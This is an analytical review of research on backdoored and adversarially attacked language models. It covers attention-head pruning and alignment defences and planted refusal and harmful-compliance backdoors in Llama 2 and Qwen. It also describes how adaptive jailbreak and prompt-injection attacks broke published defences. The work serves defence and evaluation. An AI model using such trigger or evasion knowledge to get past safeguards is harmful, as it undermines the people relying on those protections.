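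Drift is a good sign that a model has a backdoor, but a much poorer guide to where the whole backdoor is. Lyu and colleagues built a detector that inserts thousands of neutral words into clean reviews and flags the model if a word both flips its predictions and causes drift. The detector classified 94% to 97% of models correctly on four review datasets.

### What remained after pruning

Before pruning, the IMDB backdoors succeeded on 96.82% of triggered reviews, so accuracy on them was about 3%. Pruning every drifting head raised accuracy by 30.81 points to about 34%, so roughly two thirds of the triggered reviews still got the attacker's label. On the other three datasets, between 67% and 78% of triggered inputs still got the attacker's label.

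Some of the backdoor must therefore work through other parts of the model. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) found that the early layers' feed-forward networks, together with the initial embeddings, mattered most to the backdoor in the models they studied. If those networks have already written "positive" into the residual stream, pruning a late head won't erase it. Heads that respond to the trigger without shifting their main focus could also contribute, and so could self-repair.

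Even the 31 points may overstate the role of the drifting heads, because Lyu and colleagues also zeroed the matching part of the residual stream. This removes more than a head's output, since it also deletes information that other components wrote. The floor effect applies here too, since accuracy started at 3%.

The attacker achieved the first goal. On IMDB, the backdoored models scored 90.31% on clean reviews and the clean models 90.95%, and on the other datasets the two were within 0.06 points. But these scores are for whole models. Lyu and colleagues identified vulnerable heads but don't report clean accuracy after pruning, so we can't tell from their experiment whether those heads are also crucial. They pruned to study the backdoor and left a defence to later work.

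### Pruning without knowing the trigger

A defender who has never seen the trigger can't look for drift directly. Zhao and colleagues trained a backdoored BERT and noticed that the heads that lock on to the trigger often spread their attention evenly on clean text. Their defence, PURE, uses this as a clue. For each head it measures the variance of the attention weights $a_1,\dots,a_n$ at the special marker that BERT uses for classification:

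$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(a_j-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^2$$

The variance is 0 if the marker attends equally to every token, and reaches its maximum of $1/n$ if it attends to only one. Zhao and colleagues used texts of up to 256 tokens, and at that length the maximum is about 0.0039. One head in the last layer averaged under 0.0005 on clean reviews and over 0.0035 on triggered ones.

PURE first trains the downloaded model on the defender's clean data, then removes the head with the lowest variance, checks accuracy on held-out clean texts, and repeats. It stops when accuracy falls below 85%. The defender then removes the same heads from the original download and trains it again, this time with a penalty on

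$$\lVert a\rVert_2=\sqrt{(n-1)\,\mathrm{Var}+\frac{1}{n}}$$

for each remaining head. The formula shows that the two steps use the same quantity. The first removes heads whose attention is already even, and the second pushes the others towards even attention.

Zhao and colleagues tested PURE on BERT with five attacks. BadNets simply poisons the training data with rare words. RIPPLe strengthens the backdoor to better survive further training, and LWP plants it in every layer. HiddenKiller uses an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, and StyleBkd uses a biblical style. The user always trains on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, but in the first three rows the attacker had to poison the model with IMDB reviews. The last four columns give the share of triggered negative reviews that the model labels positive.

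| Attack | Clean accuracy, ordinary training → PURE | Flipped, ordinary training | Pruning only | Penalty only | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, IMDB | 92.8 → 91.5 | 83.2% | 34.9% | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| RIPPLe, IMDB | 92.6 → 91.0 | 97.4% | 57.5% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| LWP, IMDB | 92.3 → 90.7 | 98.3% | 21.1% | 83.6% | 14.6% |
| BadNets, SST-2 | 91.5 → 90.5 | 100% | 46.5% | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| RIPPLe, SST-2 | 92.1 → 91.3 | 100% | 25.7% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
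| LWP, SST-2 | 90.0 → 88.9 | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 71.1% |
| HiddenKiller, SST-2 | 91.9 → 91.6 | 41.7% | 35.6% | 40.1% | 34.5% |
| StyleBkd, SST-2 | 92.3 → 91.7 | 35.4% | 27.4% | 34.0% | 29.5% |

PURE nearly eliminates the simpler backdoors. If its errors divide evenly between the classes, a classifier with 91% clean accuracy mislabels about 9% of negative reviews without any trigger, so at a flip rate of 9.5% the trigger adds almost no errors.

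This success is weak evidence that the backdoor sat in the pruned heads. The penalty alone, which leaves every head in place, worked about as well as the full method against BadNets and RIPPLe. Pruning alone was much worse and very erratic. Against BadNets on IMDB, it left an average of 34.9% of reviews flipped, with a standard deviation of 35 points over five runs, so it evidently missed most of the backdoor in some runs.

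Pruning clearly helped against LWP when the attacker used IMDB. It cut the flip rate to 21.1%, while the penalty alone left it at 83.6%. When the attacker had the user's own dataset, pruning alone did almost nothing, and the full method still left the flip rate at 71.1%. In the same test, flip rates were still 58% for RoBERTa and 76% for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

The heads that PURE removes are jointly important for clean accuracy, even if each one is not. PURE keeps removing heads until clean accuracy drops below 85%, about seven points under its starting level. Accuracy then returns to about 91%, a small overall loss, because the remaining heads adapt during retraining, much as the translation heads did when Voita and colleagues closed their gates. An operator who pruned the same heads but skipped the retraining would have a noticeably worse classifier.

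Zhao and colleagues also describe a head that is used in both classification and the attack. In the sentence "bad film to be honest", head 11 in the last layer attends most to "bad", but when they add the trigger "bb", it attends most to "bb" instead. They cite it as one that PURE can't find because its variance on clean text is high, although elsewhere they list it among the heads with low average variance. Perhaps it spreads its attention evenly on most reviews and focuses only when a word like "bad" appears. If so, low average variance would be a poor sign that a head is dispensable.

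### Six ways to choose the heads

If backdoors are in heads that matter little on clean text, better ways of finding those heads should give better defences. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six pruning strategies for BERT on SST-2. They kept PURE's 85% accuracy limit and retrained the model after pruning.

Gradient-based pruning removes the heads whose key weights have the smallest loss gradients on clean text, and a variant adds a penalty that shrinks weights during training. Layer-wise pruning removes the lowest-variance heads in each layer, from 20% of heads in early layers to 80% in late ones. Reinforcement-learning pruning also tends to remove low-variance heads but sometimes tries removing a random one. Bayesian pruning switches parts of the network off at random and removes the heads with the least uncertainty.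 The sixth strategy combines several models, each with randomly chosen heads removed.

| Method | Sentence structure: clean accuracy | Sentence structure: flipped | Biblical style: clean accuracy | Biblical style: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.9% | 41.7% | 92.3% | 35.4% |
| Higher learning rate, no pruning | 91.5% | 33.4% | 91.3% | 28.2% |
| PURE | 91.6% | 34.5% | 91.7% | 29.5% |
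| Gradient-based | 91.6% | **31.7%** | 91.3% | 30.3% |
| Gradient-based with weight penalty | 92.7% | 33.6% | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| Layer-wise variance | 92.6% | 37.4% | 92.5% | 33.0% |
| Random, several models | 92.4% | 37.5% | 92.6% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 35.5% | 92.8% | **28.1%** |
| Bayesian | 92.6% | 37.4% | 92.6% | 29.5% |

Gradient-based pruning worked best against the sentence-structure trigger, and reinforcement learning worked best against the biblical style. But random pruning did about as well as the layer-wise and Bayesian methods against sentence structure, and slightly better than the layer-wise method against style. Using a higher learning rate with no pruning came within 1.7 points of the best result for sentence structure and within 0.1 points for style. The choice of heads seems to matter less than one would expect if the backdoor sat in a small, separate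 set of heads.

These two triggers are a difficult test, though. Zhao and colleagues found that even a model with no backdoor flips fairly often on such texts, because rewriting a review in another structure or style can lose some of its meaning. If a clean model would flip 25% or 30% of them, the differences between methods will be small even if one strategy works well. The figures for ordinary training, the higher learning rate and PURE are also identical to those Zhao and colleagues published. They probably come from the earlier experiments, so a gap of one or two points could reflect a difference in set-up.

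### Suspicious heads that the task uses

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* assumes nearly the opposite. Its method looks for heads that have a large effect on the loss and attend to the same tokens as another head. The reasoning is that several heads attend to the trigger because it is such an easy cue, while in clean text they attend to different things.

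In a backdoored version of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the 99th percentile of similarity between heads' attention patterns rose from 0.91 on clean text to 0.99 on triggered text under BadNets. Under HiddenKiller it rose from 0.89 to 0.97. The method gives each head $h$ a safety score

$$S_h=1-\left[\alpha\max_{j\neq h}\cos(A_h,A_j)+(1-\alpha)\frac{G_h}{\max_j G_j}\right]$$

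where $A_h$ is the head's attention pattern and $G_h$ its gradient importance. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a head with a similarity of 0.99 and 90% of the highest importance scores 0.055 and counts as suspicious. A head with the same similarity but only 10% of the highest importance scores 0.455.

The defender keeps the suspicious heads rather than pruning them, and trains their attention to match the average of the safe heads. The defender then retrains the model on a few clean texts, with a much lower learning rate for the suspicious heads so that the backdoor doesn't return. Unlike PURE, this method requires the defender to catch a triggered text while the model is in use, although the defender doesn't need to know which part of the text is the trigger.

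The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, both in percent, for BERT:

| Task and attack | No defence | PURE | Alignment only | Alignment and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BadNets | 92.7 / 99.7 | 90.6 / 17.0 | 83.4 / 18.4 | 91.1 / 11.2 |
| Sentiment, HiddenKiller | 89.3 / 94.2 | 88.4 / 35.3 | 81.1 / 15.0 | 90.0 / 15.7 |
| News topics, BadNets | 92.2 / 99.1 | 90.4 / 18.2 | 79.4 / 13.2 | 90.8 / 9.9 |
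| News topics, HiddenKiller | 88.4 / 95.0 | 88.5 / 33.7 | 83.6 / 10.4 | 89.9 / 11.4 |

The advantage over PURE is largest against HiddenKiller. HiddenKiller's trigger is a sentence structure, with no single word for a head to attend to, so it produces less of the concentrated attention that PURE targets.

Alignment by itself blocked most attacks, but it lowered BERT's clean accuracy by 4.5 to 12.8 points across ten combinations of task and attack. The paper attributes this to semantic information that the suspicious heads carry and may lose during alignment. If those heads had served only the backdoor, changing them should have had little effect on clean accuracy. Alignment changes heads without removing them, so it doesn't directly test which ones are crucial, but the drop is better evidence that the two sets overlap than PURE's figures are that they are separate. Retraining again hides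 the accuracy loss in the final result.

*DetectViT* (2026), which studies image transformers, reports that all the heads attend to a small visible patch, but respond differently to a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Similarity between heads therefore isn't a universal sign of a backdoor. When every head attends to the trigger, a search for unusual attention can't separate any crucial heads from the rest.

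### A few backdoor heads in chat models

The best evidence for a small, distinct set of heads comes from larger models that generate text. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted three backdoors in Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. One relabelled world news as sport, one made the model refuse every request, and one made it answer harmful requests. To find the heads responsible, they recorded each head's average output on triggered prompts, inserted it into runs on clean prompts, and measured how much this helped produce the backdoor's output. They report that ablating about 3% of the heads lowered attack success by about 90%. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a later version of the paper, repeats the claim.

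The refusal backdoor was much harder to remove. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reports both the original results and its own. With 32 heads ablated (about 3% of Llama 2's heads), the attack still succeeded 69.5% of the time in Llama 2 and 90.6% in Qwen in the original experiment. The replication got 65.2% and 74.2% on new prompts.

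Even these figures overstate the ablation's effect, because they count only exact copies of "I am sorry. I can not help with that." Many of Llama 2's other answers were refusals that began "We are sorry". In the replication, the backdoor still succeeded about 99% of the time when every refusal was counted.

Ablating the heads also damaged answers to prompts without the trigger. In Qwen, these answers got worse after two heads were ablated, but the backdoor did not weaken noticeably until four were. In Llama 2, ablation had no visible effect on the backdoor until it reached 32 heads, and by then ordinary answers had also got worse. This suggests that the models also use these heads for normal answers, but the replication replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, which can disrupt a model for other reasons. Its author proposes trying averages instead.

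### Triggers that borrow existing heads

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap directly in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied three language models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during initial training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French or German.

To find the trigger heads, Lasnier and colleagues ran English passages with a fake trigger of the same length. They replaced one head's output with its average under the real trigger and recorded how much more likely the next French or German word became. To find the ordinary language heads, they used no trigger and compared English passages with passages already in the other language. They then took the top ten heads from each ranking and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists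 divided by the number on either. For two lists of ten that share $s$ heads,

$$J=\frac{s}{20-s}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared between three and six heads. Unrelated lists would average less than 0.01. Ablating the shared heads also made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. It had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because their training data contained so much French.

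Some overlap was likely because this backdoor makes the model write French, which it could already do, and it presumably has to use the components that produce French. A backdoor in a toxicity classifier is similar, since "non-toxic" is one of the classifier's two normal answers. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also use existing heads.

The trigger had a recognisable effect much earlier, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. A backdoor might therefore consist of early components that do little besides recognise the trigger, and later heads that produce the answer and are also used for ordinary inputs. In such a toxicity classifier, removing the part that recognises "cf" could leave normal performance almost unchanged, while removing the later heads would also let ordinary insults through.

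## Does switching off vulnerable heads protect against a new attack?

Switching off vulnerable heads corrects the classification of many old adversarial examples, but there is little reason yet to expect it to stop a new attack. Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested it only on examples they had made against the intact classifiers, and did not attack the classifiers again after switching heads off. In other studies, defences that blocked nearly all the old attacks failed almost completely against new ones.

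### Recovery as more heads go off

In their held-out tests, Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off the one, two, three or five heads that had ranked highest on the other half of the attacked comments. Accuracy, which started near zero, rose to:

| Classifier | One head off | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 50.9% | 65.7% | 76.6% | 84.7% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 71.6% | 75.1% | 76.9% | 77.0% |
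| BERT, ToxiGen | 23.1% | 24.0% | 24.5% | 33.4% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 24.0% | 32.0% | 36.0% | 39.7% |

In the RoBERTa Jigsaw classifier, switching off L6H1 accounts for nearly all the recovery, while BERT keeps improving as more heads are switched off. It isn't clear whether switching off the extra heads lowers clean accuracy, or by how much, because the study doesn't report clean accuracy with three or five heads off. It also doesn't report Llama Guard 2's clean accuracy after suppression.

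With one head switched off, these results are within one percentage point of those on the full set. This is a fairly easy check, though, because both halves come from the same dataset, attack and intact classifier.

The study's separate pool of attacked comments, used to compare demographic groups, is a harder check. With two heads off, three of the classifiers scored within five points of their held-out results, but RoBERTa on Jigsaw scored 56.8%, compared with 75.1% on the held-out half. This may be because the pool contains a larger share of insults, which suppression hardly ever corrects in that classifier.

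### Suppression compared with retraining

The study also compared suppression with two ways of retraining the classifier. In adversarial training with the fast gradient method (FGM), the program shifts each comment's token vectors in the direction that raises the loss, and the classifier learns to label the shifted version correctly. In data augmentation, the classifier trains on a mixture of three clean comments to every attacked one. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy on attacked comments, in percent:

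| Classifier | Intact | Two heads off | FGM | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9 / 0.0 | 94.7 / 66.0 | 95.0 / 42.7 | 88.7 / 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5 / 0.0 | 93.9 / 73.1 | 94.9 / 69.0 | 83.6 / 59.1 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 / 0.2 | 81.4 / 29.1 | 83.2 / 35.0 | 82.9 / 45.3 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 / 0.0 | 85.5 / 29.8 | 86.9 / 38.7 | 86.5 / 58.9 |

Suppression did best on attacked Jigsaw comments and worst on attacked ToxiGen statements, where augmentation came first.

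Some of these gaps are very small. The percentages for the four classifiers are out of 503, 242, 512 and 450 comments. On BERT Jigsaw, suppression beat augmentation by one comment, 332 to 331. On RoBERTa Jigsaw, it beat FGM by ten comments out of 242, about one standard error.

The FGM figures are also best-case results, because in all four cases the table uses the training epoch (one pass through the training data) with the highest accuracy on the attacked comments. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, this was the first epoch, at 69.0%. Accuracy fell to 12.4% after the second and never rose above 32% again. A developer who couldn't see the test results would have had no reason to stop after one epoch.

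### Why the ranking reverses between datasets

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the reversal to how many heads the classifiers rely on. The Jigsaw classifiers depend on a single bottleneck head, so switching it off blocks the attack, while augmentation disrupts the head and lowers clean accuracy. The ToxiGen classifiers rely on many heads, so they can learn from attacked statements without disrupting any one of them. Similarly, they attribute the FGM collapse to the Jigsaw classifiers relying too heavily on the bottleneck head after training on shifted vectors.

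The head measurements fit this account. Removing the most crucial head raises the clean loss at least six times as much on Jigsaw as on ToxiGen. But the study compares only two datasets, and about 8% of the Jigsaw test comments are toxic, compared with half of the ToxiGen statements. Because suppression on Jigsaw mostly moves labels towards "non-toxic", this difference in class mix could produce much of the reversal.

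A classifier that never flags anything scores 92.1% on the clean Jigsaw comments. On the attacked ones, it would score about 89% for BERT and at least 78% for RoBERTa, judging by the share of toxic comments that best fits the suppression results. It would therefore beat all three defences on attacked comments without catching any insults.

The class mix also makes it hard to tell how much augmentation harmed the Jigsaw classifiers. BERT's clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.7%. The augmented classifier would score 88.7% if it caught 90% of ordinary insults and wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless comments. Its average accuracy over the two classes would then be 89%, well above the intact classifier's 78%. But it could equally have become worse on both classes, and only separate results for each class would show which happened.

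Two experiments would test the explanation more directly. Ablating L9H5 in the augmented BERT classifier would show whether that head's role has changed. A second experiment would be to train and test ToxiGen classifiers on data with 8% toxic statements. If suppression then performed better without a single dominant head, the class mix would be the better explanation.

### Old examples and fresh attacks

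Let $f$ be the intact classifier, $g$ the defended one, and $X_f$ the test comments after an attack on $f$. If $A$ is accuracy, a static evaluation and an adaptive attack measure different gains:

$$G_{\text{static}}=A(g,X_f)-A(f,X_f),\qquad G_{\text{adaptive}}=A(g,X_g)-A(f,X_f)$$

In the held-out check, $G_{\text{static}}$ carried over to unseen comments altered by the same attack. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used only one attack method, so they didn't test whether suppressing the same heads helps against a different one. They also didn't attack the suppressed classifiers to measure $G_{\text{adaptive}}$.

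They almost certainly scored the retrained classifiers on old examples too. The totals of 503, 242, 512 and 450 are the same for every defence, and each is a tenth of the original set of successful attacks on that classifier. This matters more for retraining than for suppression, because a retrained classifier is a different model. In the transfer test by Shen and colleagues, an undefended second model correctly labelled 42% to 74% of the texts that had fooled the first. All eight scores for the retrained toxicity classifiers are within or below that range, so retraining BERT in the ordinary way from a different random start might have done as well.

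Switching off a vulnerable head could make a new attack easier. In the earlier three-head classifier, switching off head A corrects the prediction on the attacked input but lowers the clean margin from 3.0 to 1.0. A new attack then has to lower the margin by just over 1.0, whereas the old one had to lower it by more than 3.0. The old attack lowered head B's contribution by 0.9 as a side effect, which is almost enough. The danger is greatest when the head switched off is also crucial, as L9H5 and L6H1 are on Jigsaw.

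The toxicity study also shows that old adversarial examples can be misleading. Texts that had fooled BERT or RoBERTa transferred to Llama Guard 2 at most 15% of the time. But when Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked Llama Guard directly, they counted 1,609 successes on 2,000 ToxiGen statements, or 80%. Llama Guard labels only about 69% of such statements correctly without an attack, so at least 14% of the counted successes must be statements that it already got wrong. Even so, the direct attack must have flipped at least about 70% of the statements that it had labelled correctly.

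### The standard of adaptive evaluation

Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works and will adjust to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply this standard to language models. They cite Anish Athalye and colleagues (2018) for the principle that an evaluation is convincing only if it includes strong adaptive attacks. They also cite Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2020) among researchers who broke published defences with variants of simple, known attacks.

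Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate was above 90% for most of the defences.

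Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model keeps to its task. Prompt Sandwiching and a similar defence called Spotlighting held the success rate of a standard set of attacks to as little as 1%. But a new automated attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People in a public contest also found 178 successful attacks on Prompt Sandwiching and 265 on Spotlighting.

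Tuning a defence on known attacks didn't help much against new ones either. RPO uses a protective prompt optimised against existing jailbreaks, and two new attacks succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time. Data augmentation may have the same weakness, because it also learns from examples of a known attack.

Two studies from 2026 found smaller but substantial gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rate over all cases would probably be lower.

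*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) is closer to head suppression, because one of its defences removes the parts that an attack uses. The attacker tries to work out from a tokenizer's vocabulary whether particular data was used to build it, and the defence removes the tokens that reveal this. After the removal, the original attack scored 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. New attacks scored 0.653 and 0.694, and the better one used traces left by the removal.

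None of these defences switches off heads in a classifier, so the results don't show that doing so would fail. However, they suggest that a large gain against fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will also help against attacks adapted to it.

### Do different attacks use the same heads?

If each attack exploits different heads, a list of vulnerable heads made from one attack will be of little use against the next. The evidence is mostly indirect. Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, summarised each head's attention pattern as a small image and measured how much the image changed when an attack altered a film-review sentence. Across ten attacked sentences, the size of the change for a single head varied by a factor of up to 100.

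This shows that different altered sentences disturb different heads. But the ten examples don't compare attack methods, and a disturbed head isn't necessarily vulnerable.

Perez and Reinauer also trained a second classifier that sees only these images, and ranked the heads by how much they influenced it. The rankings depended heavily on the task. The second classifier labelled 89.0% of IMDB reviews correctly with the ten best heads for film reviews, but only 70.7% with the ten best heads for judging grammar.

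The toxicity classifiers are more consistent across datasets. L9H5 is the most vulnerable head in both BERT classifiers, and L6H1 in both RoBERTa classifiers. In the held-out tests, the Jigsaw and ToxiGen classifiers share two of their top five heads: L9H5 and L10H11 for BERT, and L6H1 and L0H7 for RoBERTa. Two lists of five heads picked at random would share two or more heads less than 1% of the time.

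All four lists come from the same attack, so the overlap could reflect the attack as much as the model. Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that the bottleneck is a property of the architecture. To test this, they could choose heads using one attack and measure recovery on examples from another. The first version of their paper named L0H2 and L1H3 as vulnerable, but neither is in the top five for either BERT classifier in the revision. A head list can evidently change a lot between set-ups, although the two versions may differ in more than the attack.

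### Defences without a fixed list

Suppression always switches off the same heads, which gives an attacker a fixed target. Dynamic attention, which Shen and colleagues proposed in 2023, varies what it blocks each time the model runs. In each layer, it finds the tokens that receive the most attention and stops the other tokens from using them. It blocks a random number of tokens, usually between 10% and 20% of the text. The method needs no retraining and no examples of attacks.

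Shen and colleagues measured both static and adaptive gains with a large BERT model. These are the results for the synonym attack TextFooler:

| Task | Clean accuracy, ordinary → dynamic | Old examples that still work | Fresh attack succeeds, ordinary → dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 93.0% → 93.1% | 33.5% | 47.5% → 52.9% |
| Toxic tweets (Twitter) | 93.6% → 92.1% | 62.7% | 41.7% → 45.3% |
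| Spam email (Enron) | 98.3% → 96.7% | 37.8% | 44.0% → 16.0% |

On toxic tweets, switching off vulnerable heads stopped 37% of the old adversarial examples but did slightly worse than no defence against a fresh attack. On reviews, the gain against old examples was also misleading. On spam, the fresh attack succeeded much less often, so a defence can still work under adaptive evaluation. Two other attacks gave similar results, except that one of them became somewhat less successful on reviews.

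Randomness also gives an attacker extra chances. When the attacker could submit each old tweet ten times, 81.5% got through at least once. Someone trying to post an insult on a platform could easily resubmit it.

The same study shows that adversarial training can fail against a new attack. On product reviews, it raised clean accuracy from 93.0% to 94.6%, but TextFooler's success rate also rose, from 47.5% to 53.7%. Shen and colleagues attribute such failures partly to training on a different attack from the one used in the test.

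They also designed two attacks specifically to get around dynamic attention. Their conclusion that the defence held up is too strong, because the stricter attack did worse than the ordinary one and so was a weak test. It found altered reviews for only 6.9% of the texts, and 55.2% of those fooled the defended model, which makes about 4% of all texts. The ordinary attack fooled the model on about 16%, calculated the same way.

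A newer method builds steadiness into training. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, calculate an upper limit $\mathcal{A}_{ifjg}$ on how fast number $f$ in the attention output at token $i$ can change with number $g$ in the vector of token $j$. They add these limits to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ART}}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_{i,f,j,g}\mathcal{A}_{ifjg}$$

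$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to every head, so nobody has to decide which ones are vulnerable. The table gives accuracy on IMDB film reviews and the training time for BERT. The other three defences train on altered inputs or estimate the risk from them.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger | Minutes per epoch |
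|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 4.5 |
| PGD training | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% | 18.9% | 45.6 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 40.6% | 36.6% | 49.5 |
| DSRM | 93.4% | 56.3% | 54.1% | 67.2% | 13.2 |
| ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% | 4.5 |

ART gives by far the best accuracy under attack here and adds almost no overhead. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, its accuracy was 64.5% under TextFooler but only 43.4% and 42.3% under the other two attacks, so testing with TextFooler alone would have considerably overstated its robustness. Bouri and colleagues suggest that the attacks alter text in different ways, so the penalty helps more against some than others.

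Some of the reported figures need checking. An appendix gives a clean IMDB accuracy of 99.8% and nearly the same accuracy under attack, which doesn't fit the 91.9% in the main results. The full penalty would have about 39 billion terms per layer for a text of 256 tokens, yet ART added only 2.4 seconds to each epoch, so the code presumably uses an approximation that needs much less computation.

In an image model, ART cut the summed limits in one layer from 833 to 0.04. If that is the full sum, the layer's attention output barely responds to its input, which is close to switching off every head in the layer. Bouri and colleagues used only standard attacks and designed none to exploit this. An attacker might be able to exploit the parts of the model that the penalty does not cover, such as the embeddings and feed-forward networks.

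### What a convincing test would involve

A test of head suppression could follow these steps, with most of the work in the last three:

1. Train at least five copies of each classifier from different random starts. Choose the heads separately for each copy, because a result from one copy may not recur.
2. Use equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, and report the two classes separately. With 1,000 comments per class, the margin of error is about three points.
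3. Choose the heads and the number to switch off on one set of comments, then measure clean accuracy and recovery on another. Choose the stopping point for any retrained classifier in the same way.
4. Compare the chosen heads with random sets that change the classifier's output by a similar amount. With 19 random sets, an equally random choice would come first only one time in 20. Include a shifted decision threshold and, for retraining, an ordinary classifier trained from a new random start.
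5. Choose heads with one attack and test them on several others, including an attack that doesn't use gradients.
6. Attack every defended classifier afresh, with at least as much computing time as the attack on the intact one. Start from all the comments that the classifier labels correctly, so that accuracy doesn't begin at zero.
7. Let the attacker know which heads are off and try to exploit the remaining ones. Include human attackers if possible, since Nasr and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks on language models are still unreliable and that people often do better.

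Suppression would pass if it raised accuracy under the fresh attacks in both classes, by more than switching off random sets of heads did, with an acceptable loss of accuracy on clean comments. The fresh attack is the easiest important addition to the toxicity study. Furniturewala and Zubiaga already have the attack program and the list of heads, so they would only need to run the program against the model with those heads switched off.
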